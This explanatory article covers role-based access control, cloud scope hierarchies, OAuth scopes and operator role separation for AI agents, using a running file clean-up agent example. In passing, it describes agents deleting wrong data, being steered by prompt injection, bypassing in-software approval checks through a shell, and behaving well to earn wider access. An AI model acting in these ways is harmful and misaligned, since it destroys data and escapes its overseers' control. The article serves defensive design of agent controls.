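# Role-based access control and cloud identity boundaries for AI systems and their operators

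## What are roles, permissions and identities in an AI system?

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a method for deciding who may do what in a computer system. An administrator defines roles, usually one for each kind of job, gives each role a set of permissions, and assigns people to the roles. People get permissions only through their roles. When an accountant leaves the company, the administrator deletes one assignment instead of searching every file and program for the accountant's name. Cloud providers build roles into their identity and access management (IAM) systems, which identify who sent a request and decide whether to allow it.

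AI agents now send such requests too. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, for instance reading a database or deleting a file. An organisation that runs one has to settle what the agent may touch. It also has to settle what the people around the agent may do, because anyone who can rewrite an agent's permissions controls everything the agent can reach. Those people are its operators: they build, configure, approve, run or supervise the system. (Some AI companies use "operator" for the business that deploys a model. Here it means a person.)

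Suppose a company keeps its files on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in two storage containers, called "buckets". The `work` bucket holds project files and a folder named `temp/`, and the `backups` bucket holds the backups. The company wants a clean-up agent that lists files and deletes temporary ones, but the agent must never touch the backups. Ana administers security, Ben builds the agent and Chen runs it. The difficulty is that deleting a stale temporary file and deleting the only copy of last year's accounts are the same operation on different objects.

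### Principals, permissions and credentials

A principal is any identity, human or software, that can request access to a resource. Ana, Ben, Chen and the agent should be four principals. If Ben lets the agent use his login, there are only three, and nobody reading the logs can tell Ben's actions from the agent's. In July 2026 Microsoft advised organisations to give each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose, rather than a shared secret or a reused service account.

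Authentication establishes which principal is calling, and authorisation determines whether that principal may perform the action it requests. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), the first formal description of RBAC, places logging in outside the model and everything a user does afterwards inside it. The distinction matters for agents. If the clean-up agent asked to delete a backup, it would pass authentication because its credentials are valid, so of the two checks only authorisation could block the request.

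A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects. In S3, the AWS storage service, operations have names such as `s3:GetObject` (read a stored file) and `s3:DeleteObject` (delete one). A policy is a written set of rules that grants or refuses permissions. Each statement in an AWS policy has an effect (allow or deny), a list of actions and a list of resources, and it may add conditions. Ana might write a policy that allows the agent to list the bucket `work` and to delete objects whose names begin with `temp/`. The cloud can check how a file's name begins, but deciding whether the file is temporary takes judgement. If Ben's programs save temporary files among the project files, a folder-based policy cannot distinguish them.

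The word "role" has a second meaning in AWS. In textbook RBAC, an administrator assigns a role to a user, who keeps it until someone removes it. An AWS role is itself an identity that another principal takes on temporarily. The principal calls the AssumeRole operation and receives temporary credentials: an access key, a secret key and a session token. Sample code from AWS requests credentials that last 3,600 seconds. Until the credentials expire, anyone who holds them can act with the role's permissions, minus any removed by a session policy, which is a restriction attached to that one set of credentials.

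A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to do something like delete a file. Tools are functions, such as "list files" or "delete file", that the software around the model offers; the model picks one and fills in the details. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents reach tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools in that form. The server needs AWS credentials to do anything on AWS. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop typically uses whatever credentials the developer has configured, so the developer in effect picks the principal. A hosted agent runs under an execution role that its deployers chose.

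An agent's list of tools and its list of permissions are therefore separate, and teams can easily restrict one and forget the other. Ben could remove the "delete file" tool but leave the agent a general command shell, which it could use to delete stored files without using an MCP server. AWS points out that least privilege on the underlying role still applies when the agent uses the shell. If the role lacks `s3:DeleteObject`, neither the shell nor the tool can delete the stored files.

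### The formal model

RBAC has a compact mathematical core. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set it out as a public draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has these parts:

- Five basic sets: USERS, ROLES, OPS (operations), OBS (objects) and PRMS (permissions, each of which ties operations to objects).
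- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES. The pair (u, r) is in UA when user u has role r.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES. The pair (p, r) is in PA when role r holds permission p.
- A set of sessions. Each session s belongs to one user and has a set of active roles, which must be a subset of the roles that UA gives that user.

Both assignment relations are many-to-many: a user can have several roles, a role several users, and the same goes for permissions. The draft then defines a function, CheckAccess, that decides each request. For a session s, an operation op and an object ob:

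CheckAccess(s, op, ob) is true if and only if some role r is active in s and ((op, ob), r) ∈ PA.

So a request passes only if an active role holds the permission. Ana could set up the clean-up agent with two roles:

| Role | Permission it holds (PA) | Who has it (UA) |
|---|---|---|
| file-lister | list `work` | the agent, Chen |
| temp-cleaner | delete in `work/temp/` | the agent |

Say the agent opens a session with only file-lister active. It can list the bucket. If it tries to delete `work/temp/old.log`, CheckAccess returns false because the agent has the temp-cleaner role but has not activated it. Once the agent activates temp-cleaner, the same request passes. A request to delete something in `backups` fails in every session the agent could open because none of the agent's roles grants that permission, even though no rule in the model forbids the deletion.

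Roles can also inherit from one another. A role hierarchy is a partial order on ROLES, written r₁ ≥ r₂, in which the senior role r₁ has all the permissions of the junior role r₂ and every user of r₁ counts as a user of r₂. Each role inherits from itself, a role inherits from the juniors of its juniors, and no two different roles inherit from each other. If Ana makes temp-cleaner senior to file-lister, she needs to give the agent only temp-cleaner. But if she later lets file-lister list the backups because Chen needs it, the agent gains that permission too, even though nobody changed temp-cleaner.

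The two sources differ slightly on how inheritance works inside a session. In *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996), activating a senior role also grants the permissions of its junior roles. The 2001 draft lets each implementer decide whether inherited roles are activated automatically or separately. Anyone who relies on keeping a role switched off needs to know which rule the product follows.

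For simplicity, both papers define a user as a human being, but they note that the definition could be extended to autonomous agents. Adding the clean-up agent to USERS therefore requires no new mathematics. The 1996 paper also separates ordinary permissions, which cover data and resources, from administrative permissions to edit the users, the roles and the two assignment relations. The basic model assumes that a single security officer, Ana in the example, holds the administrative permissions. An agent that could edit PA could give itself access to the backups.

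### From 1992 to a standard

Sandhu and colleagues trace roles to the multi-user systems of the 1970s, before the theory of role-based access control. They describe mainframes with an "operator role" (yet another sense of "operator") that could use every resource but not change permissions, and a security officer who could change permissions but not use any resources.

The US defence department's 1983 security criteria recognised two kinds of access control: discretionary, in which a user who has access to something can pass that access on, and mandatory, in which the system compares a person's clearance with the secrecy label on a document. In 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that neither suited a hospital or a bank. The staff there do not own the records they work with, so they should not be the ones granting access. A doctor, for example, may prescribe medicine but cannot give a nurse permission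 to do so. Controlling who changes a record, and how, also matters more in these organisations than controlling who reads it.

Their model had three rules. A user must have an active role to do anything after login; the user must be authorised for that role; and the user can carry out a transaction only if the role is authorised for it. They stressed the "only if" in the third rule because holding the right role is necessary but may not be sufficient, and a system can add further limits. Their example is a trainee who has the supervisor's role with some of its transactions blocked. The 2001 draft changed this to "if and only if", but cloud systems have gone back to "only if". An administrator can limit a role with a separate control, such as an AWS permissions boundary, so the principal's effective permissions (what it can do once every applicable policy is combined) may be fewer than the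 role's own policy suggests.

Sandhu and colleagues defined a family of four RBAC models in 1996. RBAC₀, the minimum, has users, roles, permissions and sessions. RBAC₁ adds hierarchies. RBAC₂ instead adds constraints, such as a rule that no one may have two particular roles at once. Such rules support separation of duty, which means splitting a sensitive job between people. RBAC₃ has both hierarchies and constraints. Sandhu and colleagues also complained that "RBAC" meant something different to every vendor, and that complaint led to the standard. NIST's *RBAC Library* records a consolidated proposal in 2000, and NIST dates its adoption as an American National Standard to 11 February 2004. INCITS, the committee that maintains the standard, published *Information technology* (2012), number 359-2012, which the American National Standards Institute's store lists as the most recent edition.

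RBAC is often confused with two related methods, access-control lists and attribute-based access control. An access-control list is attached to an object and names who may do what to it. This makes it easy to see who can open one file but hard to see everything one person can open. Sandhu and colleagues observed that finding out what a group may do on a Unix system generally means searching the whole file system. A role should make both questions about equally easy to answer. Attribute-based access control bases decisions on properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances, such as department, sensitivity or time of day, and it can work without roles.

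In practice, systems combine these methods. Route Fifty (2011) reported on a draft revision of the standard in which a role would set the maximum privileges and individual attributes would narrow them. A companion standard, INCITS's *Information Technology* (2012), provides a framework for such dynamic conditions, which a purely role-based system may handle poorly. An AWS policy with conditions attached to a role works similarly.

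### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Under the principle of least privilege, a principal should hold only the permissions its job needs. Seamons (2017) quotes an early wording from computer scientist Jerome Saltzer's 1974 article on the Multics operating system, which applied the principle to programs and "privileged" users. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* extended it to every user.

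RBAC helps with this, though how much is debatable. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote that RBAC makes it easy to enforce minimum privileges for ordinary users. Sandhu and colleagues were more careful, writing that a security officer can configure roles so that each has only the permissions its tasks require, but that the model also allows bad configurations. The second view is safer for cloud accounts, because an agent could have a role named "temp-cleaner" with permission to delete everything and still satisfy every rule in the formal model.

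Ferraiolo and Kuhn described three practical steps: identify the job, find the smallest set of privileges that performs it, and confine the user to that set. The second step is harder with agents. If the clean-up job were an ordinary script, Ben could read the source code, note every cloud call it makes and ask Ana for exactly those permissions. An agent picks its actions at run time. According to AWS, inspecting its code shows which tools it has but not which ones it will use or on what.

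The designers of RBAC had people in mind, and people also choose their actions at run time. But human roles are often broad because the organisation relies on the person's judgement. A developer with permission to delete any stored file recognises the production data and leaves it alone. An agent with the same role has the same broad permissions without that safeguard. It can also make thousands of calls in a few seconds, so Chen may notice the first wrong deletion only after the last one. In the past, organisations granting permissions did not have to plan for something as unpredictable as a person and as fast as a program.

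AWS therefore advises assuming that an agent may use any permission it holds, whatever its builders intended. It describes four ways this could happen.

- The agent could misread a request. AWS's own illustration is close to the example here: an agent that clears out temporary files takes production data for temporary and deletes it.
- An outsider could plant text that steers the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.
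- The agent could reason its way to a wrong conclusion, for instance that data in frequent use is idle and costs too much to keep.
- A compromised MCP server could misuse the agent's credentials while the agent itself does nothing odd.

These are scenarios, and AWS doesn't say how often they occur, so the principle is a design assumption rather than a finding. It seems sensible for deletion, since a single wrong call can cause unacceptable harm.

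In the 1996 model, the user decides which roles to activate in a session. Sandhu and colleagues saw this as an aid to least privilege, because someone with a powerful role can keep it switched off until the work calls for it. This protects against a careful person's slips, but much less so if an agent does the switching, because whatever leads the agent to delete the wrong file can also lead it to activate temp-cleaner first. Unless something outside the agent controls activation, Ana should count every role the agent *could* activate as part of its reach.

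The 1992 idea of a transaction is, if anything, more relevant now. Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave users permission to run a specific procedure on specific data, rather than general read and write access. A bank teller recording a deposit and a supervisor entering a correction may need the same access to the same files, but they are allowed to run different procedures. An agent with direct `s3:DeleteObject` permission and a shell, by contrast, composes its own procedures as it goes. Ben can restore some of the older restriction by building a tool that accepts only a file name inside `temp/` and only deletes that file. The role behind the tool still has to be narrow, in case the agent finds a way around the tool.

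CheckAccess takes a session, an operation and an object, and does not take earlier requests into account. Sandhu and colleagues said that controlling sequences of operations lay outside RBAC, though other controls could sit on top of it (permissions that follow the task are one attempt). This gap is wide for agents because, as Microsoft notes, they chain actions across systems without a person approving each step. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look harmless by itself, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

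Microsoft also describes how an agent can end up with more permissions than it needs. A team gives the agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so someone grants it write access, but more than the new task requires. The clean-up agent's permissions could easily grow in the same way. Chen might ask for a report on storage costs, and Ben might add read access to the backups so that the report is complete. A month later, someone might widen "read" to "manage" to clear an error message.

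AWS advises organisations to decide how much damage they could accept if the agent acted outside its intended use before considering what the agent needs. For Ana, this means letting the agent list the contents of `work` and delete files in `work/temp/`, with no access to `backups`. If the agent mistakes a backup for a temporary file and tries to delete it, the request fails. If it mistakes someone's unsaved draft in `temp/` for rubbish, the draft is lost. A tighter role would not prevent this, because the agent needs the same permission to do its job.

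## What does a scope level limit?

Ana's rule for the clean-up agent specifies a place, `work/temp/`, and an operation, deleting. It doesn't specify whether the agent must ask Chen before each deletion. People use the word "scope" for all three kinds of limit. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a scope is the set of resources that a role reaches. In OAuth, a standard for giving apps limited access to online services, it is a string that names something an app may do. In AWS's guidance on agents, it is a level of independence. Tightening one of these limits doesn't tighten the other two, so a "tightly scoped" agent could still be able to delete every file the company owns, provided someone approves first.

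### Where a permission applies

Cloud providers arrange resources in a tree. Azure's tree has four levels. Management groups contain subscriptions, subscriptions contain resource groups, and resource groups contain resources, such as a storage account or a virtual machine. To give a principal access, an administrator creates a role assignment. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* lists the three elements of an assignment as the principal, the role and the scope. Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* explains that lower levels inherit role permissions from higher ones.

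This changes the formal model a little. In the 2001 NIST draft, a permission already includes its objects, so a role reaches the same objects whoever holds it. Azure moves that choice into the assignment. Instead of the pair (u, r), Ana records a triple (u, r, s), where s is a point in the tree. Leaving aside denials and conditions, the access rule becomes:

A principal may perform an operation on a resource if and only if at least one of its role assignments has a role that includes the operation and a scope that is either the resource itself or a level above it.

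The same role can therefore be harmless in one assignment and disastrous in another. Google Cloud follows the same logic with different levels, which Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* lists as organisation, folder, project and resource. Suppose the company keeps its files there, with `work` and `backups` in one project. Google offers a ready-made role, Storage Object Admin, that lets its holder read, add and delete stored objects. Ana could grant it to the clean-up agent at either of two levels:

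| Where Ana grants the role | Delete in `work/temp/` | Delete elsewhere in `work` | Delete in `backups` | Delete in a bucket added to the project next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The bucket `work` | yes | yes | no | no |

A busy administrator is likely to make the project-level grant, because it works immediately and keeps working when Ben adds buckets. But it also gives the agent access to things that didn't exist when Ana made the decision. The bucket-level grant protects the backups but still exposes the finished project files. The easiest fix is probably for Ben's programs to write temporary files to a separate bucket. Ana can then grant the role on that bucket alone, without anyone having to get a folder pattern right.

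Mistakes made high in the tree are hard to correct lower down, because both clouds add grants together. In Microsoft's example, a user's Reader role on a resource group has no effect because the user also has the Contributor role, which allows changes, on the whole subscription. If Ana granted the agent Storage Object Admin on the project, giving it a read-only role on `backups` would not stop it from deleting the backups. She would have to remove the project-level grant or write an explicit denial. According to Google Cloud's troubleshooting guide, a project's permissions apply to every resource in the project unless a deny policy blocks them. Azure checks for deny assignments before it checks roles.

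The mistake can also be hard to see. On Google Cloud, a user needs permission to view a folder's or organisation's policy before they can see what a resource inherits from it. Ben might inspect `backups`, find no mention of the agent and conclude that it has no access, even though it inherits access from a folder whose policy he can't view.

AWS has a similar tree, but it works differently. An organisation has a root, with organisational units below it, accounts below those, and resources inside the accounts. Administrators can attach service control policies to the upper levels, but these policies only cap what accounts can do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that they grant no permissions, so an administrator must still grant permissions inside the account. Accounts also don't inherit an "allow" from a service control policy higher in the tree. AWS's *SCP evaluation* states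 that every level from the root down to the account must have an explicit allow. A "deny" does carry down the tree, as an AWS blog post explains.

The difference is easiest to see in set notation. Let Gᵢ be the permissions that level i allows a principal. Before any denials:

- On Azure and Google Cloud, effective permissions = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ.
- On AWS, effective permissions = (G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ) ∩ (what policies inside the account grant).

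An "allow" at the top of an AWS organisation limits an agent's permissions without granting any, so an administrator who learned on Google Cloud and expects it to grant access will find that the agent still can't do anything. That mistake is inconvenient but safe. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because an administrator who treats an organisation-level grant on Google Cloud as only a limit gives the agent access across the whole company.

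On AWS, Ana sets the scope by listing resources in the role's own policy instead of choosing a level. She can list `work/temp/*`, which is narrower than either row of the table above, or `*`, which covers every bucket in the account.

### Which operations and data a permission covers

A grant on `work` still has to specify what the agent may do there. In Google Cloud Storage, the Storage Object Creator role lets people upload files but not read or delete anyone else's, which suits a shared drop box. Storage Object Admin adds reading and deleting files, but not deleting buckets. Neither role fits the clean-up agent, which needs to list and delete project files but not read their contents or add new ones. Google advises administrators to create a custom role when no ready-made one fits.

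Azure also separates permission to manage a resource from permission to use the data inside it. A role definition lists management operations under Actions and data operations under DataActions. Azure then subtracts any exclusions, listed under NotActions and NotDataActions respectively, to determine what the role permits. An exclusion removes an operation only from that role. Because role assignments are additive, a second role can still grant the operation.

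Microsoft's July 2026 advice on agents recommends that administrators limit an agent by resource (such as a subscription or site), by data (a collection, label or level of sensitivity) and by operation (read, write, export or administer). Limiting by label could keep an agent from accessing a confidential contract that someone saved in `work` while still letting it access the files around it. When a job involves both reading and writing, Microsoft also recommends separate roles or tools for each, with an extra approval for high-impact steps such as deletions, exports and privilege changes.

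Export is the hardest of the four operations to block for an agent. A person can count the rows in a customer list without sending it anywhere, but an agent passes whatever it reads to a language model, and the text can appear later in an email or support ticket that the agent writes. Blocking export therefore means limiting the tools that send data out as well as the permissions on the data.

Much of the software that agents connect to, such as calendars and document stores, expresses these limits as OAuth scopes. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes a standard for giving a third-party application limited access to a web service, for example on behalf of the data's owner. The application asks for one or more scopes, and the service issues a token that carries the ones it grants. *RFC Errata* (RFC Editor, 2021) describes a scope value as a space-delimited list of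 case-sensitive strings. The service decides what each string means, and each extra string adds access.

A permission string usually describes a kind of access and may not say where that access applies. Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft 365, has a permission called `Files.Read.All`. According to Microsoft's permissions reference, it allows an app to read all files in all site collections in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, without a signed-in user. For years, an app that needed one folder might have had to request a similarly broad permission.

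Microsoft now offers a set of "Selected" scopes to fill the gap. They began with `Sites.Selected`, which restricts an app to chosen site collections, and now extend to lists, list items, folders and files. An administrator first consents to the scope, which grants no access by itself, and then adds a permission entry for the app on each item it may use. Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) gives a script that grants an app the `write` role on a single folder, and the administrator repeats the command for each additional folder or file.

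Suppose Ana moves the clean-up job to SharePoint. The agent has the string `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` and one entry, which gives it write access to a folder called Temp. Then Chen asks for a company-wide storage report, and Ben gets `Files.Read.All` approved so that the agent can produce it. The entry on Temp hasn't changed and the agent still can't write anywhere else, but it can now read the payroll. An auditor who checked only the permissions on the folder would conclude that the agent's access was tightly limited.

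According to the Microsoft 365 blog michev.info, the same is true of sites. `Sites.Selected` does not limit an app that also holds one of the tenant-wide `Sites.*.All` permissions (a tenant is an organisation's whole Microsoft environment). The blog also describes the method as poor at exclusion, because to keep an app out of one site, an administrator has to add an entry on every other site.

Scope strings combine in the same way as Azure's role assignments, so the broadest one determines how much access the agent has. Anyone reviewing an agent needs to see all its scope strings and roles together. The worst-case assumption that AWS recommends for agents also covers OAuth scopes and API keys.

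### How independently the agent acts

AWS's ladder appeared in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a post listed by AWS News (2025) on 21 November 2025. It starts by distinguishing agency from autonomy. Agency, which covers both the place and the operations discussed above, is what a system is permitted and able to do: which systems it can reach, what it can do there and which resources it can change. Autonomy is how far the system decides and acts without a person, including when it runs, how it chooses between available actions and whether it needs approval. AWS says that agency calls for boundaries and permission systems, and autonomy for oversight and controls on behaviour.

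The ladder has four scopes, and AWS illustrates each with an agent that arranges meetings:

| AWS scope | What the calendar agent does | Agency and autonomy | Identity controls that AWS lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | Finds free times on request; a person books the meeting | None, none | User and service authentication; read-only permissions; access only to systems the workflow needs |
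| 2: Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves | Limited, limited | User and service authentication; identity checks on whoever approves |
| 3: Supervised agency | Books the best slot without asking, after a person starts the task | High, high | User, service and agent authentication; delegation of identity for autonomous actions |
| 4: Full agency | Sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to a Friday session, and books it unprompted | Full, full | Dynamic identity lifecycle; federated authentication; continuous identity verification; attestation of the agent's identity |

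In the Scope 4 entries, federated authentication means that one system accepts a login that another has verified, and attestation is evidence that the agent is the software it is presented as. AWS doesn't define a "dynamic identity lifecycle", but it presumably means creating and retiring identities as agents start and stop.

The table first lists agent authentication at Scope 3, which suggests that an agent at a lower scope can share a service's identity, even though this muddles the logs. Microsoft's advice on dedicated identities has no such exception, and AWS's own *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that agents require their own identities, without limiting this to the higher scopes. Ana should probably read each row as a minimum.

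The other is the Scope 4 calendar agent, which books the meeting under the identity of "the user who is asking for the meeting", although nobody asked for it. Six people agreed to something in conversation, and the software inferred a request from another agent's summary.

AWS says that an agent might have high agency but low autonomy, or the reverse, but its table raises both together at every step. Suppose Ben's agent runs under a role that can delete anything in the account, but Chen has to approve every deletion. The agent fits Scope 2 by its approvals but Scope 3 or 4 by its permissions. A team would most likely choose Scope 2. AWS's implementation advice for that scope is mainly about the approval process: multi-factor authentication for approvers, cryptographically signed decisions and approval tokens that expire. The Scope 2 controls do include "read-mostly permissions for agents",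 which ought to rule out Ben's role, but they are listed under data protection and are easy to miss.

The label matters most when approvals fail, and they can fail in ways that make high agency with low autonomy much less safe than it sounds. AWS warns that a reviewer who has to approve every action may be overwhelmed and start approving by reflex. If Chen approves the two-hundredth deletion of the morning without checking it and the file is in `backups`, the file is lost. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion. If the approval check exists only in the agent's own software, the agent's credentials still permit the deletion, so an agent with a command shell can delete the file without Chen's approval.

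Other agents also fall between the four AWS scopes. Three yes-or-no questions more or less determine an agent's scope: can it change anything, must a person approve each change, and does a person start the task? The approval question doesn't apply to an agent that can't change anything, so there are six possible combinations, and the scopes leave out two. One is an agent that only reads but starts its own work. The other is an agent that starts its own work but needs approval for each change. The clean-up agent would be the second kind if it ran every night and left Chen a list of proposed deletions, which is a sensible way to run it.

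### More dimensions, or a simpler ladder?

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), Huang (2025) raises two objections to AWS's scheme. He thinks "No agency" is the wrong name for Scope 1. A read-only agent still decides what to search for, which sources to open and how to combine the results, and it can expose confidential data by doing so. He seems to be right by AWS's own definition, because reading is one of the actions a system may be allowed to take. A team that believes its agent has no agency is also less likely to ask what the agent can read.

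His larger objection is that a single ladder mixes what an agent can do to data with how freely it acts. He proposes a grid with a risk score in each cell, obtained by multiplying the row's value by the column's. (He labels the columns "agency level", although they measure what AWS calls autonomy, so anyone comparing the two schemes has to translate.)

| Data operations | Low: a person approves most or all decisions | Medium: a person approves high-risk operations | High: people review afterwards |
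|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Huang's best example is a fraud-detection agent that examines millions of transactions a day. It starts its own investigations and needs no approval for its queries, but it can't block a payment or change an account. This combination is one of two missing from AWS's ladder. The agent's main danger is that it could harvest customer data on a huge scale, so Huang suggests controls that an approval workflow wouldn't supply, such as a cap of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session touches more than 50,000 customer records. He doesn't explain how he chose those figures, but rate limits are the right kind of control for an agent that can only read.

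The scoring is less convincing. Huang argues that the fraud agent is "inherently lower risk" than an agent that can write but needs approval for everything, but his formula scores the fraud agent 3 and the writing agent 2, and he recommends stricter monitoring for the 3. The multiplication also makes "write-only" count as exactly twice as risky as "read-only", and nothing in the article supports that ratio. "Write-only" is an odd category too. His example is an agent that manages system configurations. It doesn't read application data, but it has to read the configurations to notice when they have drifted.

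The grid also doesn't account for where an agent can act. A clean-up agent that lists and deletes files unsupervised scores 9 whether its role covers `work/temp/` or every bucket in the company. For this agent, that omission matters more than anything the grid adds. Huang does tell organisations to weigh the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the systems, but neither affects the score.

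There is a reasonable case for AWS's simpler version. AWS lists controls in six areas, so its four scopes produce 24 sets of controls to write and maintain, while Huang's nine cells produce 54. A company with three hundred agents may never finish the longer exercise. AWS's guidance on secure development similarly calls for access controls that are appropriately granular but don't make software development overly burdensome.

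The ladder also works well for setting priorities. In the AWS paper *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework*, Medgyessy (2026) uses it mainly to rank risk, from minimal at Scope 1 to maximum at Scope 4, and advises starting at Scope 1 or 2 and moving up as controls mature. A rough order is enough for deciding which agents to look at first, and the calendar example shows that many ordinary agents do gain permissions and independence together.

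The ladder is a poor way, though, to specify what any one agent may do. AWS's later *Four security principles* recommends extending autonomy for one type of operation or workflow at a time, after comparing the agent's recommendations with people's decisions and the outcomes. An agent run this way has no single scope. The clean-up agent might delete log files from `work/temp/` unattended, ask Chen about anything larger than a gigabyte, and have no permission on `backups`. A short table for each agent would be a more useful record than either scheme. It would have a row for each operation, giving the resources covered, the sensitivity of the data and who must approve, in effect adding a column for autonomy to Microsoft's three boundaries.

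### Can a boundary adjust itself?

AWS lists "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation" among the controls for Scope 4. These sound incompatible with a limit. If the clean-up agent could widen its own access whenever a task seemed to require it, the boundary would be only as reliable as the agent's judgement, whose errors it is meant to guard against.

AWS's other statements favor firmer limits. The shorter overview, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, also mentions self-adjusting boundaries but adds that Scope 4 agents should never operate outside the bounds of their designed purpose. *Four security principles* goes further, calling for deterministic controls outside the agent, which give the same answer every time and which no manipulation of the model can bypass. It expects some of these controls to remain permanent for the foreseeable future because the consequences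 of certain actions are unacceptable. Medgyessy's list for Scope 4 instead has "self-securing boundaries" and names service control policies as the maximum boundary.

These statements fit together only if there are two limits, one inside the other. Let O be a fixed outer limit and Iₜ an inner limit that can change over time. The agent's effective permissions at time t are then

Eₜ = Iₜ ∩ O,

and Eₜ ⊆ O whatever happens to Iₜ. For the clean-up agent, O might permit deletion only in `work/temp/`, while Iₜ sets which subfolders the agent can clean today. If the inner limit goes wrong and opens everything, the agent still can't delete a backup.

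It also matters whether the inner limit is tightened or loosened, and what adjusts it. AWS doesn't specify which component does this. Tightening is fairly safe to automate because the worst outcome is usually an interrupted job, though an interruption could be serious for an agent that responds to attacks. AWS recommends a version of automated tightening called graceful degradation, in which the system requires more approvals, removes some actions or disables the agent when monitoring detects unusual behaviour.

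Automatically loosening an agent's scope is riskier, even when a separate program decides. That program relies on evidence such as the agent's recent record, and the agent produces much of that evidence. An agent steered by an attacker could behave perfectly for a week, then misuse the extra access it is given.

AWS expects specialised agents that control the scope of other agents to replace some of the fixed rules eventually, because they may make better decisions than people struggling with complicated policies. It says this can only come with experience and evaluation. AWS may be right about the inner limit, where human administrators already make plenty of mistakes. Letting agents control the outer limit would remove the guarantee in the formula, which holds only while O stays fixed. A person like Ana therefore has to hold the permission to change O, and neither the agent nor the program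 that supervises it should be able to obtain that permission.

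## Which roles should human operators hold?

Ana can change the clean-up agent's outer limit, so she could also remove that limit. Ben writes the agent's instructions and Chen approves its deletions, so each has a different kind of power over the same files. Least privilege therefore applies to these three people as well as to the agent.

### Dividing the powers

One reasonable division for the clean-up agent looks like this:

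| Power | Ana, security administrator | Ben, builder | Chen, supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the agent | No | Yes | No |
| Draft changes to its instructions or tools | No | Yes | No |
| Put a drafted change into service | Yes | No | No |
| Assign the agent's role | Yes | No | No |
| Approve its deletions | No | No | Yes |
| Run it | No | Test copy only | Yes |
| Read its logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
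| Shut it off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch it back on | Yes | No | No |

Ana is refused the other permissions because she controls the agent's role. If she could also create an agent or write its instructions, she could give it any permission and set it to work without involving anyone else. If she could run the agent, she could choose its tasks, and if she could approve deletions, they could bypass the only check by someone who knows the files. These restrictions fail if she can assign herself Ben's or Chen's role, so a second administrator should have to confirm any change to her own roles.

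Ben can't deploy his own changes because a second person should see them first. He can't assign the agent's role either, because he could then widen it whenever his code hit an error. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* lists widening roles in this way as a common mistake. He can't approve deletions that his program proposes, and he runs only a test copy, whose role gives it access to a bucket of dummy files. He can't restart the agent after a shutdown because the fault may be in his code.

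Chen can't create the agent or draft changes to it, since he could write in a deletion and then approve it himself. He is also under the most pressure to finish the clean-up, so he is a poor choice for widening the role or restarting an agent that somebody stopped. He can't deploy Ben's changes either, but this has the weakest justification of any restriction in the table. A company with few security staff could reasonably give that power to him instead of Ana, provided he can judge what a new tool does.

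All three can read the logs, but none should be able to alter or delete them. Reading the logs can also do harm, because they may contain anything the agent read. If the agent handled payroll files, Ben should lose read access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes a similar distinction on its site for developers. According to its *Claude Console roles and permissions*, a Developer can view session traces (records of what an agent did) and a Limited Developer can't, though both can manage keys and credentials.

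Everyone can shut the agent off because wrongly stopping a clean-up does little harm. Restarting it is riskier. Microsoft gives each agent a "sponsor", who answers for its purpose and can disable it, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether sponsors can re-enable a disabled agent. One passage says that sponsors, unlike technical owners, can't, while another lists enabling among the sponsor's powers. A company that depends on this difference between sponsors and owners should test whether it exists in practice.

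### Keeping people and agents apart

The table works only if Ben and the agent can't act as each other. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* divides this into two requirements. Identity separation means the agent runs under an identity no person uses. Permission separation means that identity has least privilege and never inherits a person's permissions. AWS rates the risk of skipping this practice as high.

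For an agent on AWS, the guidance recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name and a tag that marks it as an agent. Human operators sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's login service for staff. Each human role has a trust policy, which defines who may assume the role and should exclude agents. A service control policy then blocks any principal tagged as an agent from assuming a role tagged as a human operator's, even if that role's trust policy is too permissive. This block depends on the tags, so Ben shouldn't be able to edit them.

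AWS concentrates on agents taking on human roles, but it also matters when humans take on agents' roles. If Ben can assume the clean-up agent's role to debug a problem, he can delete the files himself, and the log entry will show the agent's role.

### Why editing an agent can amount to holding its role

Suppose Ben has no permission to delete anything in `work/temp/`. If he can edit the live agent, he can tell it to delete every file there, and it will do so under its own role. CheckAccess, the test from the formal model, returns true, because it ignores who wrote the instructions. The permissions within a person's reach are therefore roughly

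Reach(u) = P(u) ∪ P(a₁) ∪ … ∪ P(aₙ),

where P(u) is what person u's own roles allow and a₁ to aₙ are the agents that u can edit. This is an upper bound, since the agent might refuse or an approver might step in. A reviewer who looks only at P(u) will still miss most of what a busy builder can do.

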